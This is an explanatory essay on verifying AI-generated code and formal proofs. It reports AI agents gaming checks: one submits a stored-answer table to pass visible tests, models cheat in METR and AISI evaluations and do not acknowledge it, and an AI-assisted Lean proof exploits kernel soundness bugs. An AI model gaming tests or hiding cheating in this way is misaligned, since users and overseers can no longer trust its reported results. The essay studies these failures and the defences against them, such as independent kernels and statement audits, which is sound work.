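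In one of their cases, an agent building a compiler (a program that translates source code into instructions for a computer) first wrote a genuine one of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it produced a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible tests, which passed 97% of those tests and none of the hidden ones. The search kept the table because its score on the visible tests was higher.

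Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, features that worked separately failed when combined. Weaker models also had larger gaps, so part of the gap is ordinary inability that the visible tests didn't detect. More searching did not close the gap, and the worst cases often became worse.

Gaming can also distort measurements of what a model can do. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tried to estimate how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time a human would need. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted attempts to cheat as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered neither figure reliable. The model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had evaluated with the same software setup.

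The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks, with no clear trend by capability. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for one of these models, GPT-5.4. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, 57.1% of judges' decisions classified the submitted solution as reward hacking. A prompt that stressed validity lowered the rate by only about 6 points.

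None of these rates can be used directly as *f* for a patch sent to a maintainer. Several of the tasks were designed to tempt the models to cheat, and AISI counted attempts whether or not they worked. Some cheating also leaves the artifact correct. Rogero relays an audit by the coding company Cursor, in which an AI auditor judged that 63% of one model's successful bug fixes came from finding a known solution. This makes the fixes weaker evidence of the model's skill, but a maintainer might still reasonably merge a correct fix that the model copied from the internet.

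### People search too

Scientists also search against a check when they analyze the same data in many ways and report only the analysis that worked. Suppose the data contain no real effect, and each analysis has the usual 5% chance of appearing to find one. If the analyses are independent, 20 of them give a 64% chance of at least one publishable result. The stricter check in the invented model takes 10,000 attempts to reach a similar chance of a false pass, 63%. Programmers also edit code until the tests pass, and an author can send a flawed paper to one journal after another until a referee misses the flaw.

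People may be less inclined than AI models to exploit the check itself. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), o3 exploited it in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another, where it could see the whole scoring function. METR also paid people to do its tasks, with rewards for high scores, and knew of only one who had cheated in the same way. But people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and METR occasionally caught them doing that.

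Some AI work involves very little search. A mathematician who asks a model once for a short lemma and submits the answer has searched less for something the referee will accept than a colleague who has rewritten a broken proof six times. But an agent can run a program's tests hundreds of times while answering a single request, so one prompt doesn't always mean one attempt.

### Should scrutiny follow search pressure?

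These cases support basing scrutiny on how hard a person or machine searched for a pass. The scientist who ran 20 analyses would then get more checking than the mathematician who used one prompt, whereas a rule based on the label "AI" would do the reverse. This approach would also concentrate effort on weak checks, where repeated attempts most reduce what a pass shows.

It can't replace information about the source entirely. Thaman's models faced the same tasks with very different results, so two patches that each took one attempt may carry different risks if they came from different models. Training is a form of search pressure too, but a count of attempts leaves it out. For the proposal to work, a producer would have to report:

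- how many attempts they made on this claim, including failed and abandoned ones, and how many passed;
- how many other claims they tried, and how they chose which to submit;
- what the search could see, whether only pass or fail, a score, or the tests themselves;
- whether the system had trained against the same check or a similar one.

The failed attempts are essential. To limit the total risk that a self-improving system will accept a bad change, *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) counts every decision the checker makes, including rejections. But attempts can be hard to count. An agent that revises one proof 300 times has made either 1 attempt or 300, depending on how much each revision builds on the last. Someone who uses a commercial model and doesn't know how the company trained it may be unable to provide the final item.

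Even the producer may misjudge how strongly the checker steered the search. *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?* (2026) argues that a search program's settings don't show this, and that researchers have to measure it during the run. The paper uses the average contribution of the checker's score, relative to how much the rest of the objective varied. That average can't distinguish strong pressure in a few steps from weak pressure throughout. AISI found that models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, so asking the model would not be a good substitute for measurement, and the software that runs the model would have to log the run.

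A simpler remedy is to run a second check that the search did not use. Suppose a claim that passed within 10,000 attempts has a 0.61 probability of being true. If an independent check accepts every valid proof and 1% of invalid ones, a pass raises that probability to 0.994. Running the original check again would add nothing if it always gives the same verdict on the same proof.

AI judges are often too alike to provide that independence. Iyengar found that a third of wrong answers on one mathematics test fooled at least six of eight judges. Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading judges were worth about two independent votes. A human reader, a new set of tests or a different method of proof may be more independent.

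A hidden check also loses value each time a producer learns the result and tries again. If a maintainer lets a contributor resubmit until the private tests pass, the contributor is searching against those tests too. But the maintainer can count the resubmissions without relying on the contributor to report them.

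## Can a proof checker accept a false proof?

Proof assistants have bugs, like other programs. A *soundness bug* is one that lets a proof assistant accept a proof of a false statement. People usually demonstrate one by getting the system to prove False, a formal statement that by definition has no valid proof. Every statement follows from False, so anyone who can prove False can also prove that 2 + 2 = 5.

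An honest mathematician is unlikely to run into a soundness bug, because a mistake in the proof would have to coincide with a mistake in the kernel. A search for any proof the checker will accept, valid or not, could find such a bug much sooner. In 2026, people were using AI models to look for these bugs.

In March, Tristan Stérin used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to look for proofs of False. The model found seven in Rocq, two in nanoda (Chris Bailey's independent checker for Lean proofs) and none in Lean's official kernel. This doesn't show that Lean is sounder than Rocq, because the model had better expert hints for Rocq.

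Leonardo de Moura, who started the Lean project, then argued that a successful exploit has to get past several independent kernels. A reader who also runs the official kernel will catch a false proof that relies on a bug in nanoda. By the same reasoning, nanoda should protect readers from bugs in the official kernel.

### The Collatz "disproof"

On 22 July, Lean's developers fixed a soundness bug in the official kernel that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean users can write *metaprograms*, programs that construct proofs, and a malicious one could use the bug to prove any statement, even a false one. But according to Lean's release note for version 4.32.1 (2026), the metaprogram had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it could already cheat in cruder ways. The bug did not affect readers who checked the finished proof separately, as Lean's developers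 recommend for untrusted work.

Three days later, Ramana Kumar published what looked like a disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it's even, or triple it and add one when it's odd, you eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, you get 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Kumar had produced the Lean proof with AI assistance, and it contained no "sorry", the placeholder that Lean users write where a proof is missing. Both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it.

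A real disproof of the Collatz conjecture would not have been absurd that week. On 20 July, Levent Alpöge had announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known claim about when polynomial maps have polynomial inverses, and credited the AI system Claude Fable with work leading to it. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz confirmed it in Isabelle, a different proof assistant, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). That counterexample is an explicit formula, so a sceptic could also check it with ordinary algebra. But a disproof of Collatz need not name a starting number that fails, so a sceptic may have nothing to test by hand.

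On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of False and reported it. Nobody then had to find the error in the argument about Collatz, since a kernel that accepts a proof of False will accept a proof of any statement. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) writes that the developers submitted a fix an hour after the report. They released it the same day.

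The proof exploited two unrelated faults. Lean lets people define a type of object in terms of itself, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. In some of these definitions, the official kernel dropped one part without checking it. Nanoda checked that part, but its older version failed to verify a name in a different kind of expression. Kumar's proof used the part that the official kernel dropped to hold an expression that the old nanoda would wrongly accept.

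When someone writes the same definition in normal Lean code, the software that prepares it for the kernel catches the problem. The proof had to use metaprogramming to send the definition directly to the kernel, so this can't have been an ordinary slip in a mathematical argument.

It is less clear whether the AI system set out to fool both checkers. A week before Gopinathan's report, Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda fault and Bailey's project had fixed it. According to de Moura, Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that both faults were found at about the same time because models strong enough to find them had become available. If so, the model wouldn't have needed Chen's report. A model pushed to produce a proof that passes could also have exploited both faults without aiming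 to deceive its user, just as agents in programming tests find shortcuts.

No earlier result is known to have depended on the fault. Ordinary Lean code couldn't reach it, and the repaired kernel still accepts Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. Someone could have bypassed the normal safeguards in a proof outside Mathlib, but rerunning the proof on a current version of Lean would expose that.

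De Moura's argument from March still holds, with a qualification. The exploit did have to get past two kernels, and an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it. De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, but that people who rely on it need current versions of both kernels. The period after every fix is risky, because an attacker (or a model that reads bug reports) can learn from the fix where to look while many users still run the old version.

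### More faults in August and September

The Collatz case led to a wider clean-up. Lean's notes for version 4.33.0 (2026), released on 10 August, list a dozen changes to the kernel and related code, including fixes for three more soundness bugs. One of these bugs could go undetected by a careful reader who checked an exported copy of the proof with only the official kernel. On 21 August, Lean's version 4.33.1 (2026) closed three more ways to prove False, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported using the company's internal models.

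That makes eight soundness bugs fixed in a month. Some of them probably already existed in March, when Stérin's search of the official kernel found nothing, so a failed search by one model is weak evidence that a kernel is sound.

The other checkers would have helped with most of these faults, but no single one would have been enough:

| Fault in the official system | Did nanoda catch the false proof? | Other checkers |
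|---|---|---|
| Unchecked part of a definition (the Collatz case) | Only in its updated version | lean4lean had the same fault |
| An answer that depended on which questions the kernel had handled earlier | Yes | A new checker by Breitner also caught it |
| A faulty test of whether something is a proposition | No | Lean's developers believe lean4lean does not have the fault |
| A memory counter that could overflow | Not affected | Not affected, unless built on Lean's own runtime software |

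The last fault was in memory management, not logic. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, a specially built input could corrupt the kernel's data while it ran. The same release also replaced an outdated copy of GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic on very large numbers, because old versions can give wrong results in rare cases. Trusting the kernel therefore also means trusting the code that manages its memory and does its arithmetic.

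According to Lean's notes for version 4.34.0 (14 September 2026), only a deliberately constructed input can trigger Selsam's three faults. The faults matter to someone checking a proof from an untrusted source, but not to a team that only compiles its own code.

A false proof can also pass even when the kernel has no fault. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, the security company Trail of Bits showed the Lean editor putting blue check marks beside a nonsensical proof of the theorem. Lean can save time by running a calculation as compiled code and accepting the answer as an axiom. For one text-handling function, the compiled code and the mathematical definition gave different answers in an extreme case, and Trail of Bits used the mismatch to prove a contradiction.

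The company found this while using GPT-5.6 for code review. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory problem about three hours after the report and corrected the remaining mismatch within five days. The blue check marks did not show the problem, but a reader who had used Lean to list the proof's axioms would have seen an extra one from the compiled calculation.

### How the defences work

The oldest defence against false proofs is a small kernel that checks each proof without relying on the tools that found it. But an ordinary Lean project compiles the author's files before anyone checks the result, and those files can contain programs. A hostile program might tamper with the checker or with the statement the reader thinks it is checking.

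Exporting the proof deals with much of this. A tool writes the theorem, its proof and everything they depend on into a plain data file. A separate checker reads only that file, so it can check the proof without running any of the author's code. Few people would want to read the file, because it spells out a great deal that the author never wrote. In a forum discussion that began with Breitner (2026), *Lean Kernel Arena*, James Hanson counted 572 lines in the export of a basic fact about addition that takes two lines in Lean.

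Export also lets outsiders write their own checkers. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the kernel, describes this as more than an afternoon's work but within reach of "citizen scientists".

Lean's developers combine these ideas in a tool called comparator. As Lean's *Comparator* documentation explains, it works like this:

1. The reader writes a trusted file that contains the statement and leaves the proof blank. The author submits a file with the same statement and a proof.
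2. Comparator compiles both in a sandbox, a restricted environment that should stop hostile code from affecting the rest of the computer.
3. It exports both results as data.
4. It confirms that the two statements match, along with every definition they depend on.
5. It confirms that the proof uses only axioms on an approved list. This step would stop the Trail of Bits proof.
6. It runs the exported proof through Lean's kernel, and also through nanoda if the reader has turned that on.

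Nanoda is off in the sample configuration, so a reader who copies the sample checks proofs with only one kernel. According to Lean's release note of 28 July, the Collatz fault could be exploited even through comparator. With nanoda turned on, a false proof passes only if both kernels accept it.

Even then, Lean's reference manual lists several things the reader still has to trust, including the sandbox, comparator's own code and the logic. The reader also has to have written the right statement, and checking the proof with more kernels can't fix a wrong one.

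### How much a second kernel adds

Suppose, with invented figures, that at any given time there is a 10% chance that a determined searcher could find a soundness bug in a checker. If two such checkers have independent faults, there is a 1% chance that both are vulnerable. With a third independent checker, the chance that all three are vulnerable is 0.1%.

Multiplying the false-pass rates for individual proofs instead would be too optimistic. If each kernel accepted one bad proof in a million, this would imply that both accept only one in a trillion, which may be reasonable for honest mistakes. But a searcher who knows about a fault in each kernel can build one proof that exploits both, as Kumar's did, and it will pass every time. Safety against a searcher depends on whether each kernel has a fault that the searcher can find, however rarely an ordinary proof would hit it.

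The calculation also fails if the checkers have the same faults. Lean4lean, a checker begun by Mario Carneiro and written in Lean, shared the Collatz fault because it handled these definitions in a way taken from the official kernel. The Lean Kernel Arena's page on lean4lean describes it as "not really an independent implementation". In the invented example, adding a close copy of the first checker would leave the risk at about 1%.

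It may not be possible to write a checker that is completely independent of the official kernel. Breitner points out that nobody has settled what an outside checker should do in odd cases, and asks whether the specification is whatever the official kernel does. If so, people writing new checkers will study the official kernel and may repeat its mistakes.

Breitner built the Arena, a public site that runs many checkers on the same collection of valid and invalid proofs. In slides from June, Lean's developers argue for having several checkers because disagreements between independent kernels expose bugs that neither would have caught alone. Writing the first tests had already revealed problems in both outside checkers Breitner was testing.

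The Lean Kernel Arena had five checkers in February and 36 entries by late November, some of them versions of the same program. One is written in COBOL and another in the typesetting language TeX. Fifteen entries, including the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean, rejected all 97 invalid proofs.

A checker that rejects all 97 invalid proofs in the Arena could still accept a different one. The tests are public, so developers can keep fixing a checker until it passes, and many of the tests cover tricks that were already known. The Arena is more useful for checking that a known fault isn't present in other checkers and doesn't return in later versions.

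### Smaller kernels or more of them

Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of Isabelle, thinks the Collatz case also bears on how much a kernel should do. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on the blog Machine Logic, Paulson objects to putting complicated features in the part of the system that everyone has to trust. Paulson does not claim that Isabelle is safe, and notes that people have found soundness bugs in it too and that someone might find "a new and monstrous bug" tomorrow.

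HOL Light, a proof assistant with a much simpler logic than Lean's, has a kernel of about 500 lines, compared with about 8,000 for Lean's. HOL Light's kernel contains only a few basic rules. When someone defines a recursive function (one that refers to itself), software outside the kernel constructs it from simpler pieces and proves that the construction works. A bug in that software normally makes the proof fail, whereas the same bug in a kernel that handles recursive definitions itself may let a false theorem through.

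Lean's history gives this argument some support. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that nobody found a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version, during its release history. Lean 4's developers added fast arithmetic on large numbers, the kind of nested definition involved in the Collatz case, and a built-in way to extract a component from a structure, and soundness bugs followed. Several of the problems of summer 2026 involved the same features. The Collatz proof exploited nested definitions in the official kernel and component extraction in nanoda, one of Selsam's faults also concerned extraction, and GMP does the large-number arithmetic.

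Lean 3's clean record is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody could use a 2026 AI model to search it for bugs while it was in use. A smaller kernel might not have prevented the memory fault.

One reason to accept a larger kernel is that users of Lean and Rocq want to run programs inside their proofs, and doing every calculation through a handful of basic rules can be slow. Another is that they want to keep complete proofs that others can inspect. HOL Light is designed mainly to produce theorems and can discard the steps that led to them, which saves space but leaves less for an independent checker to examine. So some of the complexity Paulson objects to comes with the stored proofs that de Moura's defence depends on.

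De Moura describes the Collatz fault as an error in the code, not a flaw in the theory behind Lean. If he is right, other people's implementations of the same theory are a sensible remedy, and Lean's developers have promised to invest in more of them. But the theory has grown along with the kernel. Carneiro had proved Lean's earlier logic consistent, assuming standard set theory and some additional axioms about very large infinite sets. According to *Lean4Lean*, that proof no longer applied directly because of Lean 4's new features. The project's aims include repairing this gap and proving that a checker follows the theory.

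Paulson's remedy makes a fault in any one kernel less likely, and de Moura's makes it less likely that a fault in one kernel is enough to get a false proof accepted. A community could do both. In the invented example, halving each kernel's 10% risk would cut the joint risk of two independent kernels from 1% to 0.25%. A simpler logic would also be easier to specify, so people writing a second kernel would have less reason to copy the first. But simplifying Lean's logic now would mean rebuilding a very large amount of existing mathematics, whereas anyone can add a checker without asking users to change their proofs.

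### Should only AI proofs face the stricter checks?

Lean's developers originally made comparator for a series of competitions in which language models write the proofs. Their manual also recommends it for proof marketplaces and "unaligned AI", but not for everyday work by honest authors.

The best reason for this division is that an honest author is extremely unlikely to hit one of these faults by accident. If a false theorem would waste 1,000 hours of other people's work, spending an hour to set up comparator is worthwhile only when the chance of catching a false proof is above one in 1,000. The chance is probably far lower than that for a proof someone wrote by hand, but it may not be for a proof from a model that ran thousands of attempts against the kernel, particularly if the model could read about recent bugs.

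Stricter checking has other drawbacks. Someone has to write the trusted statement and keep the checkers up to date, and comparator cannot handle proofs that rely on compiled calculations. A mathematician halfway through a project has little reason to do any of this every day.

But a journal or library can set up the tools once and use them for every submission, and the checks run quickly. In the Arena, the official kernel needs about 34 minutes of processor time to check the whole of Mathlib, and the fastest checker needs about one minute. When checking is this fast, there is little reason to ask who wrote a proof before running a second kernel on it.

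Exempting human authors would also give people an obvious way around the check. They can copy a published exploit into their own proof, or submit a model's proof under their own name. In a forum discussion about building a hardened checker, Rute (2025) proposed that any failure of its guarantee should be as shocking as a kernel bug and be fixed as quickly. That guarantee would be less useful if authors could avoid the checker by not disclosing that they used AI.

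The manual's rule that un-reviewed AI proofs count as malicious is also hard to apply to long proofs, because it suggests that human review can move a proof into the honest category. That may work for a page of Lean, where a reviewer could notice a metaprogram doing something strange. But Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's last theorem is 13 million lines long, according to Trail of Bits. No reviewer could read all of that closely enough to vouch for it, so its readers depend on the kernels whether or not a person has looked at the code.

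The September release note makes a more practical distinction, between proofs from an untrusted source and code that a team compiles for itself. Under that rule, a stranger's handwritten proof would get the same machine checks as a stranger's AI-generated one. Teams would still have to decide how to treat their own AI agents, which write code inside the project but may search as hard as any outsider for something the checker will accept.

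## Does the statement that was checked say what is claimed for it?

*Statement fidelity* is the match between a formal statement and what its author says it means. No kernel can check this match, because the intended meaning isn't in the file.

Take the claim that there is a finite set of whole numbers in which every member is larger than some other member. This is false, because the smallest number in the set isn't larger than any of the others. A formal version might read

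∃ finite set S, ∀ x ∈ S, ∃ y ∈ S, y < x

or, in words, "there is a finite set S such that for every x in S, some y in S is smaller than x". A kernel will accept a one-line proof of this, which chooses the empty set. The empty set has no members, so no member breaks the rule. If the author adds that S must have at least one member, the statement becomes false and no valid proof exists.

The same mistake can occur in a definition. If someone defines a new kind of network and forgets to exclude networks with no points, a theorem that a remarkable network exists may be true only because the empty network qualifies. If the definition's requirements contradict each other, no network meets them, so any statement about all such networks is true.

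Lean's conventions for arithmetic also cause trouble. Its functions have to return an answer for every input, so 2/0 is 0, and 2 − 3 is also 0 if the numbers are natural numbers. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) gives an example in which M contains the numbers *a*² + 1 and N contains the numbers *b*² − 4*b* + 5, where *a* and *b* are positive whole numbers. The exercise is to show that N contains everything in M and more. In the formal version, *b*² − 4*b* becomes 0 whenever it should be negative, so N loses the numbers 1 and 2. M still contains 2, so the formal statement is false.

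### How common are faulty statements?

That exercise comes from an audit of five collections of formal problems that researchers use to measure how well AI systems prove theorems. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that scan the statements for known sources of error. When a program finds a division, for example, it tries to prove from the problem's assumptions that the divisor isn't zero, and it reports the division only if the proof fails. Other programs look for numbers that disprove the statement, assumptions that contradict each other, and axioms that a solver could simply cite.

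The scans covered 13 released versions of the collections, with about 10,000 problems, and produced 4,833 findings. For 398 of these, the programs also produced a machine-checkable certificate of the fault. Neither number is an error rate. The versions include copies of the same problems, so one fault can count several times. The results table also lists 199 findings about axioms, all in one collection, which are a different problem from mistranslation. Many of the other findings are only warnings, and an AI model that reviewed the warnings for one collection dismissed 35% of them as false alarms.

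Some of the faults are easy to miss. One problem concerns an infinite word that repeats after N letters and after no smaller number. The formal version counted zero among the smaller numbers, but shifting a word by zero places always leaves it unchanged. No word could satisfy that assumption, so the theorem had a trivial proof.

The counts don't separate human authors from AI ones. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say language models translated most such benchmarks, though people wrote some of the older ones by hand, including miniF2F, a set of 488 olympiad-level problems.

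The evidence about careful human authors is better. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, spent ten months writing formal versions of the main results of 50 papers from a leading journal. They reviewed each one in depth and then asked AI models to look for errors. The models found mistakes in 11 of the 50 formal statements. In seven other cases, the theorem was false as published because the paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one.

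### Why proofs tend to pick out the statements that are too easy

Readers mostly see formal statements that somebody has managed to prove, and those aren't a random sample. Suppose, with invented figures, that a collection holds 1,000 statements, of which 900 are faithful, 50 are accidentally impossible and 50 are accidentally too easy. If a prover solves 20% of the faithful statements, 90% of the easy ones and none of the impossible ones, it produces 180 proofs of faithful statements and 45 of statements that are too easy. One in five of its proofs is of the wrong statement, although only one in twenty statements in the collection was too easy.

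A better prover that solved 90% of the faithful statements would reduce this to one proof in 19. So a reader has most reason to suspect the statement when the real problem is very hard for whoever claims to have solved it.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount that an AI system called Aristotle solved a formal version of Erdős Problem 124 that was weaker than the one Paul Erdős intended. Nobody had noticed the mistake until the system found a trivial proof.

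### How to audit a large formalization

An auditor who follows Miranda's advice reads only the main statement and the definitions it depends on. Mickus and Petkevičius (2026) explain in *ProofVMM* that this is enough because, once the kernel has accepted a complete proof, a strange lemma in the middle of it can't make a faithful main statement false.

Rute (2025), in *Checking large AI generated projects*, suggests roughly this procedure:

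1. Trace the definitions that the main theorem uses, and the definitions behind those, until you reach ones that many people already use and trust.
2. Copy the statement and those definitions into a small separate project, leave out the proofs, and have a person read it.
3. List the axioms that the full proof relies on.
4. Check the full proof, and confirm with a tool such as comparator that it proves exactly the statement in the small project.

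A definition can look right and still be wrong, so Rute also recommends test theorems, which work like unit tests for software. An auditor who doubts a definition of "prime number" could ask for proofs that 7 is prime and that 1 and 9 are not. A more demanding test is to prove that only the intended object fits the definition. An AI system can prove these theorems, since the kernel will check the proofs, but somebody still has to choose the theorems and read their statements.

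How long it takes to check that a statement says what is claimed for it depends mostly on how many new definitions it uses. In July 2026, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, received an AI-written counterexample to a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's. In *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, a post on his blog Xena, Buzzard says it took under five minutes to check the statement and compile the proof. The statement used only concepts from Mathlib, whose definitions experts have reviewed.

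Checking the statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom Math formalized with AI in October, is a much bigger job. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the statement depends on about 5,600 lines in an AI-generated library, including definitions of the sporadic groups, exceptional cases that fit no general family. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's code had proved it.

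This is reasonable evidence against some errors. If the definition of one sporadic group were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. But a definition loose enough to let extra groups onto the list would make the theorem easier to prove, and a successful proof would not reveal the error.

AI auditors can help, as they did with the *Annals* statements, but their verdicts need checking too. Mickus and Petkevičius cite a test in which about 18% of the results that Gemini 3.8 Flash judged to be formalized had only been formalized in a weaker form. GPT-6 Sol never made that mistake, but it recognized only about half of the results that had actually been formalized.

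### What the first unit-distance formalization assumed

Erdős's unit-distance conjecture concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be one unit apart. ChatGPT disproved it on 20 May 2026. Within a week, the company Logical Intelligence told Buzzard that its system had formalized the entire ChatGPT-generated paper.

Buzzard and a colleague, Thomas Browning, read the code. According to Xena, the company had proved that the counterexample works *if* a certain deep theorem of number theory is true. The proof of that theorem takes more than 100 pages, and Lean had not checked any of it. The paper relied on the same theorem, so the formalization was faithful to the paper. But anyone who heard only that Lean had verified the disproof could have believed that nothing remained to check.

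On 26 June, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced that he had guided the company's Sol model to write a version that assumed only the axioms of mathematics. It took three weeks and ran to 1.2 million lines, while Mathlib had taken nine years to reach 2.3 million lines.

Listing axioms will not always expose an assumption like the one in the May version. A missing theorem appears on the list if the author declares it as an axiom, but not if the author writes it into the statement, as "if this theorem holds, then…". In that case, a reader has to find the "if" in the statement.

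Other formalizations prove less than the headline result. Xena reports that OpenAI released about 290 results with Lean code in October, and that in around 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main theorems. Mickus and Petkevičius examined ten joint projects on fast multiplication. Of the five marked "Proved", three established the full claim and two covered only particular numerical cases.

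### When someone else wrote the statement

An auditor has much less work to do if someone other than the prover has already written the statement. The Riemann hypothesis is a claim about where the zeta function equals zero. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described its formal statement 16 months before anyone had a proof. When the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line proof on 20 November 2026, others would have noticed if he had chosen an easier version of the hypothesis.

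The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how outsiders confirmed within a day that Alpöge's theorem stated what was claimed. They put Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matched it exactly. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that the Mathlib files behind the proof matched the official ones byte for byte. Without that check, a change to a definition's meaning could go unnoticed if its name stayed the same. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that a user can redefine even the natural numbers and then prove something that only looks like Fermat's last theorem.

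Alpöge's release also includes theorems about related functions, and for those it supplies its own statements, which Mathlib's reviewers had not vetted. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through these statements clause by clause. In two of them, a single "less than" sign excludes zeros that exist and would otherwise make the statement false.

There is less public evidence of an audit for the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. OpenAI announced a solution in September 2026, with its results in Lean. In the comments on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a reader asked how much confidence the Lean proof justified. Another replied that a misstated problem was more likely than a bug in Lean, and that somebody had "presumably" checked the statement by then. Neither the post nor the comments name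 anyone who checked it. An auditor would want to know exactly which starting flows and outside forces the formal statement allows, because a mistake there could make the problem easier.

A trusted statement protects readers less if it leaves a blank for the prover to fill in. The documentation for Lean's comparator gives the example of a challenge to settle the Riemann hypothesis by supplying an answer and proving that the hypothesis is equivalent to it. A solver can supply "the Riemann hypothesis" itself as the answer, which makes the proof trivial.

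### What a proof about software leaves out

Programs raise the same problem, because a proof covers only the properties that somebody chose to state. Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a version of the compression software zlib, and proved theorems about it in Lean. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data.

The round-trip theorem alone doesn't rule out a "compressor" that does nothing, though the project's other proofs about the compression format do. The theorem also doesn't cover what happens when the program opens a file it didn't create, which is how an attacker would usually reach the program.

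In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me), a programmer describes removing the theorems and documentation from lean-zip and asking a Claude agent to attack what was left. The agent ran the program on malformed files more than 105 million times and found two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered.

One bug was in the code that reads ZIP archives, which nobody had proved anything about. A 156-byte file with a stated content size of several exabytes made the program request more memory than the computer had, and crash. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses when it runs. A request for an enormous block of memory could overflow a counter, so the runtime would set aside about 23 bytes and then try to read far more data into them.

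The agent found no memory errors in lean-zip's own Lean code, which is also good evidence for verification. But someone deciding whether to install the program would have needed to know which parts the theorems covered, and they couldn't learn that from the word "verified".

### Does AI authorship make the audit more urgent?

These cases support auditing the statement behind every formal proof, and *Asking the Right Question* (2026) points out that checking a translation takes far less work than checking a proof. The *Annals* project suggests that statements written by people should be audited too. Experts who set out to write trustworthy statements made mistakes in 11 of 50, and a mathematician who formalizes a lemma in a hurry probably won't do better.

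The argument for auditing AI work first is that the prover may have proved an easier statement than the one claimed. Repeated attempts at the translation make this more likely, since each may produce a version that the system can prove. A person can also weaken a theorem to finish a proof, but is more likely to know that the problem has changed.

This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, since none of these audits compares people and AI systems translating the same theorems. The May unit-distance formalization was faithful to its paper, and OpenAI didn't present its partial formalizations as complete.

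It seems more useful to ask who wrote the statement, and whether the prover could change it, than to ask who wrote the proof. AI systems helped produce both the Riemann proof and Axiom's proof about finite simple groups, so a rule based on who wrote the proof would treat them alike. But people wrote and vetted the statement for the Riemann proof beforehand, while readers of Axiom's proof depend on thousands of lines of AI-written definitions.

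The prover still matters somewhat even when people wrote the statement. Problem 124 shows that an AI system can find a flaw that human readers had overlooked, and a system that searches harder will find more such flaws. A surprisingly short proof of a famous problem is therefore a good reason to reread the statement, even if it has been in use for years.

Most theorems aren't famous, and nobody has written a trusted statement for them in advance. In a discussion that Rute started, Timothy Chow said that an average referee would find it very hard to confirm that a Lean theorem matches an ordinary lemma in a preprint, even with an honest and helpful author. Elliot Glazer, replying to Rute, doubted there was better advice for such a referee than to consult a Lean expert.

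## Does being told that AI wrote the code change how reviewers judge it?

A code reviewer usually knows something about the author before reading the code. A pull request shows a name and often a photo or job title, and it may include a note that the author used AI. To test whether this information matters, researchers show people the same code under different labels, so a consistent difference in how people respond must come from the label.

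These experiments measure several outcomes that people often confuse: whether reviewers who are told that AI wrote a patch rate it or its author more harshly, spend longer reading it, or find more of its bugs. Reviewers can give a lower rating or read for longer without finding more bugs. The number of bugs found matters most for deciding how much checking AI-written code should get, but it is the outcome researchers have measured least.

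### Harsher ratings

In an experiment at Microsoft, telling reviewers that the author of a piece of code had used AI made no detectable difference to their ratings. Nearly all of the reviewers already used AI to write code. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, had 447 engineers review four pieces of code each. Each piece had a fictional author, either a junior engineer ("Level 1") or a senior one ("Principal"), and a sentence saying whether that author had used AI. The researchers paired authors with code at random.

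Disclosing AI use changed the author's rated competence by −0.034 on a scale where 1 is roughly one standard deviation. The 95% interval ran from −0.130 to +0.061, so the true effect could be a small penalty, a small benefit or nothing. A senior title raised rated competence by 0.178. Reviewers also rated identical code as better, more readable and more secure when they thought a senior engineer had written it.

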